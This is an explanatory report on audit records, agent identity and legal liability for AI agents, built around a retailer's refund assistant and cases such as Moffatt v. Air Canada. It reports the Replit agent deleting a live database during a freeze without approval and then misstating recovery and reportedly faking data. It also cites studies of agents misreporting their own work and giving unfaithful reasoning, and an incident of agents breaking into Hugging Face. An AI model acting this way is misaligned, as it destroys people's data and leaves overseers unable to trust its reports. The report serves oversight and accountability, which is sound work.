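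Demonstrated improvement seems to restore trust better. Sen and Lee cite work in which robots that showed they had improved were trusted more than they had been at the start. If a retailer's assistant refused a refund because it mixed up two kettles, the retailer could pay the customer, add a rule that makes the assistant ask which kettle she means, and tell her about both.

After a mistake, the retailer should tell clerks which kind of claim went wrong, how many cases it has found and what it has changed. If they hear only that the assistant paid €900 to the wrong person, they may start rejecting its good recommendations on late parcels as well. The kind of claim that went wrong goes back a stage, and the assistant needs another 300 clean claims before it settles that kind alone again.

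## Records and responsibility

To move one kind of claim back a stage, the retailer has to know which kind went wrong and how. It learns this from an audit trail, a stored record that lets someone reconstruct a decision later. A customer who contests a refusal and the clerk who approved it also depend on this record.

### One refusal, reconstructed

Take again the customer who owns a white kettle and a steel one. Suppose the retailer sends claims below 91% confidence to a clerk, and a rule in code makes the assistant ask which item she means if two match. She still gets a refusal. The record of her claim looks like this:

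| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "My kettle has stopped heating", 20 April, 10:02, no photograph | Web form |
| Search | Product names containing "kettle": one match | Order system |
| Data read | Copy of the order of 2 March: white kettle, €40 | Order system |
| Versions | Model 3.2 requested, 3.2 used; instructions 14; refund terms 6; rules 9 | Workflow software |
| Recommendation | Refuse: 49 days since purchase, limit 30 | Assistant |
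| Confidence | 85% | Assistant |
| Threshold in force | 91%, set by the refunds manager on 3 February | Workflow software |
| Rules | Two matching items: not triggered. Above €200: not triggered. Below threshold, send to clerk: triggered | Workflow software |
| Shown to reviewer | Message, recommendation, order of 2 March | Review screen |
| Reviewer's answer | Clerk 12 accepted after 41 seconds | Review screen |
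| Effect | Refusal letter sent at 10:31 | Mail service |
| Outcome | Customer contested the refusal on 22 April | Complaints system |

In her complaint, she explains that the steel kettle is the broken one. A second clerk opens the record and works backwards:

- The assistant used the order of 2 March, so it judged the wrong kettle.
- For that order the refusal was correct, because 49 days is more than 30.
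- Her full order history lists the steel kettle as a "1.7-litre boiler". The search for "kettle" missed it, so the rule about two matching items had nothing to act on.
- Clerk 12 saw only the white kettle and could not have spotted the mistake from her screen.

The steel kettle was 23 days old when the customer wrote, so the second clerk pays and can explain what happened:

> We have refunded €40 for the steel kettle you bought on 28 March. We refused your claim by mistake, because our system listed that kettle as a "boiler" and found only your white kettle. You don't need to do anything.

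The record has to include a copy of the data as it was at the time, because a link to the live order system would show any later changes instead. If the catalogue team had renamed the boiler on 21 April, the same search would have found two kettles the next day, and it would have looked as if the rule had failed. Running the assistant again can't replace the copy, because it can take different steps for the same request.

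In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed record format for agents. They work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases, and they describe the design but do not report on its use. The format has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which would help a deployer notice an unannounced update.

In one of their invented examples, a support agent applies a 14-day policy and refuses a refund in 17 seconds. The record lists the order, the policy file and the model, but the reviewer and the detailed session log are optional. Without the log, the retailer could tell the customer which order the agent had judged, but it could not find out why the agent had picked that order, because the search results would be in the log.

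A signature lets anyone detect later edits to a record. As Kainan and Hershman point out, it does not show that the record is complete or true, and it does not prevent deletion. They cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The review found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The retailer should therefore keep the records where the assistant cannot change them, and have other software write most of the fields.

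### Who acted

Finding out who acted is much easier than finding out why, but it requires each agent to have its own identity. If an AI assistant sends a letter through a clerk's login, the mail log will show the clerk as the sender even if she never saw the letter.

Services often log an agent's action as if the user had taken it, according to South (2025) in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login. South recommends replacing this impersonation with delegation, in which the agent presents a credential, a digital proof of permission, that identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. The mail log would then show that the refund assistant sent the letter on behalf of Clerk 12.

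A separate credential also lets the retailer stop one agent without stopping the others. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, compares this to a stolen laptop, where the IT department revokes one employee's access and everyone else keeps working. If the refund assistant shared a key with the agent that orders stock, the retailer could not lock out one without the other, and the log would not show which of them had acted. South adds that retiring an agent means removing its identity from every connected system, not just revoking its current credentials.

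An agent's behaviour cannot identify it. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that the same prompt may lead to different actions each time, and that an agent has no equivalent of a fingerprint. *How to Count AIs* therefore argues for basing responsibility on who holds the key and who delegated the authority. Courts would then not have to decide whether an updated agent is still "the same" one. This works well for the refund assistant because the retailer issued its credential.

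Decisions are harder to trace when they involve a chain of agents. If the assistant asks another company's agent to check a delivery, each log covers only part of the decision. Kainan and Hershman's format has a field that identifies which session started the current one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping the agents' records coherent to whoever runs the software that coordinates them.

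### The agent's account of its reasons

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) divides the records an agent leaves into a plan, a report and a log of tool calls. The agent writes the plan and the report, whereas the log lists the calls it executed. In the kettle record, only the recommendation and the confidence come from the assistant.

Agents' reports on their own work can be wrong about plain facts. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users had described and found that the agent misreported its own actions in 679 cases, or 10.3%. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files but had reported doing so. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes where agent and developer were at odds. Both figures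 are shares of known problems, so neither shows how often an ordinary report is wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a report can misdescribe work that succeeded, so a successful result doesn't show that the report is accurate.

An agent's reasons are harder to check than its actions because tool-call logs don't record them. *Project Ariadne* (2026) tested whether an agent's written reasoning produces its answer. In one case, researchers forced the agent to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change. Its final answer was almost identical to the original, so the reasoning seems to have been a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway.

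*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable. It counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, and argues that models' explanations do help. The two findings are compatible, since explanations can be informative on average and misleading in a particular case. A complaint is about a particular case, so the retailer shouldn't answer it with the assistant's explanation alone.

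The retailer can test the assistant's stated reason by changing the fact it cites. If the assistant says it refused because 49 days had passed, a clerk can rerun the claim several times with a purchase date of 28 March. If the assistant still recommends refusal, the date was not the deciding factor. The test works only while the old model version is available, and the rerun must not be able to send letters or money.

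### The Replit incident

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), which drew on his posts, the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version of the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

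Other details are less certain. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, writes that the agent invented 4,000 user records to cover the damage. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reports Lemkin's broader allegation that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and reports. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes the data loss as permanent, which contradicts Fortune's account of the recovery.

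The agent's own explanation, that it panicked when its queries returned no data, is the weakest evidence of what happened. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, and it agreed. His question already included most of the answer. A log of the commands would show what the agent did and in what order.

Huang uses the incident to argue that approvals happen at the wrong level. The user authorises a task, the agent chooses the operations, and the harm lies in the outcome. A person could approve 47 individually reasonable operations, and the record would not show what they led to.

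The incident fits these three levels. Lemkin asked for an application, the agent chose the commands, and the harm was an empty database. But it is a poor example of approved steps adding up to harm. By Fortune's account, the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, and no one approved the harmful commands. Deleting a live database is also alarming on its own, whatever came before it. A runtime rule against that operation would have stopped it, but Lemkin had only an instruction, which the agent could ignore.

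Replit's main fix acts at the same point, by separating development databases from live ones so that an agent working on a development database cannot reach live data. The company also improved its tools for restoring data, which limits the harm when something goes wrong, and began work on a mode in which the agent only plans.

Huang's claim fits the three €190 refunds on one order much better, because each payment looks fine and only the total breaks the policy. An investigator can tell the two situations apart by checking the log for any step that a competent person would have refused if they had seen its real effect. If there is one, the deployer needs a control at that step. If there is none, the deployer needs a limit on the total or a check on the result. Huang is right that Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, doesn't specify the level at which oversight must operate.

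### Blame and control

Replit accepted responsibility for the incident, and Masad promised Lemkin a refund. In other cases, the person working most directly with the machine gets the blame.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it a "moral crumple zone". Blaming that person protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. A light on the control panel led operators to think that a valve had closed, but it showed only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Many accounts of the accident still concentrated on the operators' errors.

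Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They argue that clinicians whose role shrinks to checking AI recommendations may still be legally liable for them without understanding or controlling how the system produced them. They describe a risk and do not count how many clinicians courts have held liable.

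A manager who read only that Clerk 12 accepted a wrong refusal after 41 seconds would probably blame her for an error that others helped cause. The rest of the kettle record shows that her screen left out the steel kettle. A colleague had chosen the product name, a developer had written the search, and a manager had set her workload. The field that records what the reviewer was shown therefore protects staff as well as helping investigators.

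IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organisational chart does not prove human oversight. A deployer needs to name a reviewer, define what that person can decide and what triggers their intervention, set an escalation route, and record what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Naming a reviewer without giving them authority would only identify whom to blame. The retailer should also name the person who can change each control, such as the refunds manager for the threshold and the head of the catalogue team for product names.

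### Who answers in law

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. The airline's bereavement page ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

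In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, mostly sided with a customer over inaccurate information from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal held that the chatbot is part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

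The tribunal decided part of the case on the records each side produced. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada's contract defence failed because the airline did not produce the terms it relied on. The airline also produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped it and used Moffatt's figure.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an action by an agent. Its reasoning seems to cover a refund assistant too, since the assistant is also part of the retailer's service.

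A supplier may also be held legally responsible for its software. In July 2024, the federal judge in *Mobley v. Workday* in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, a maker of recruitment software. The applicant alleged that employers had delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday's tools, which could make the company their legal agent. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

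The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Manufacturers are liable without proof of fault if a defective product injures someone, damages their property or destroys data that they do not use professionally. If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a manufacturer without usable logs takes a considerable risk. The directive would not help the kettle customer, whose loss is purely financial, or cover a professional database like Lemkin's.

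The EU AI Act also requires records, but only for high-risk systems such as the retailer's credit assessment system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime that are relevant for spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, whose logs must include who verified each match.

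Under Articles 19 and 26, developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Like the oversight duties, these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

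A log could meet these requirements and still be of little use in a dispute. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but cannot show that effective oversight was possible if it lacks the facts needed to decide that. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes recording when authority passed between person and system, where oversight took place and who owned the final decision. In the kettle record, the fields on the threshold, the review screen and Clerk 12's answer hold this information.

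Six months may also be too short, because the evidence would be gone if a customer complained in the seventh month. The retailer should keep records for as long as customers can bring a claim, where data protection law allows it.

### Learning from overturned decisions

Each successful complaint gives the retailer a confirmed mistake and the record of that decision. A clerk who overturns a decision should also note the cause of the mistake, because different causes need different fixes.

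| What the record shows | What the retailer changes |
|---|---|
| The assistant read the wrong data, or data was missing | The search, the data or the question to the customer |
| The data was right, but the assistant judged wrongly with high confidence | The threshold or the assistant's authority for that kind of claim |
| A rule in code blocked or allowed the wrong thing | The rule, after a test on past claims |
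| The clerk had the facts and accepted a wrong recommendation | The clerk's workload, screen or training |
| Everyone followed the refund terms, and the result was unfair | The refund terms |

Raising the threshold would not have helped with the kettle claim, because it had already gone to a clerk. The retailer should instead make the search use product categories, so that it finds boilers as well as kettles.

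The retailer can then search its records for other customers with the same problem. Suppose it finds 60 refusals in six months in which the customer had a second order in the same category. A clerk could recheck them in six hours and pay anyone the retailer owes, including people who never complained. This may be the best reason to keep records of routine claims, because most customers who are wrongly refused will not contest the decision.

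Complaints are a biased sample, though, because customers contest refusals but hardly ever contest payments they were not owed. If the retailer adjusted the assistant only in response to complaints, the assistant would gradually become more generous, and the retailer would not notice the wrong payments. The retailer should use complaints to find kinds of mistakes, and a random sample of claims to estimate how common they are.

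A serious mistake, such as a payment to the wrong account, deserves an incident review that includes someone who can change the threshold or withdraw the assistant's authority. The reviewers should agree on a specific change, a person responsible for it and a date for checking that it worked. They also have to put the individual case right. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay the refund.

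### What records cost

Detailed records of refund claims contain a lot of personal information, such as photographs of customers' kitchens, and a customer may mention a hospital stay to explain a late return. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests removing sensitive passages, limiting how long the organisation keeps records, or storing only summaries. Each of these also removes evidence. For example, a summary of the kettle claim might have left out the search term that explained the mistake. The retailer could store messages and photographs separately, restrict access to them more tightly and delete them earlier, while keeping the versions, rules and thresholds for longer.

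The same record can be used to monitor staff. A manager could use Clerk 12's 41 seconds as evidence that the queue is too long, or as grounds to discipline her. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed logging software to meet Article 12. The logs identify the customer organisation that used the system but not the individual who oversaw it. Recording individuals would require changes to the login and logging systems, and might conflict with privacy. The retailer could store a code instead of a name, let only people handling complaints or incident reviews match codes to names, and use only team averages to plan shifts.

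Nobody will read most records. At 1,000 claims a day, six months produces about 180,000 records, and reading each for one minute would take 3,000 hours. The retailer should therefore decide in advance which patterns its software looks for and who receives the results. A weekly search could list refusals to customers with another order in the same category, acceptances that took under ten seconds, and actions under a credential that should no longer exist. If nobody has time to follow up a list, the retailer should shorten it or assign someone to it.
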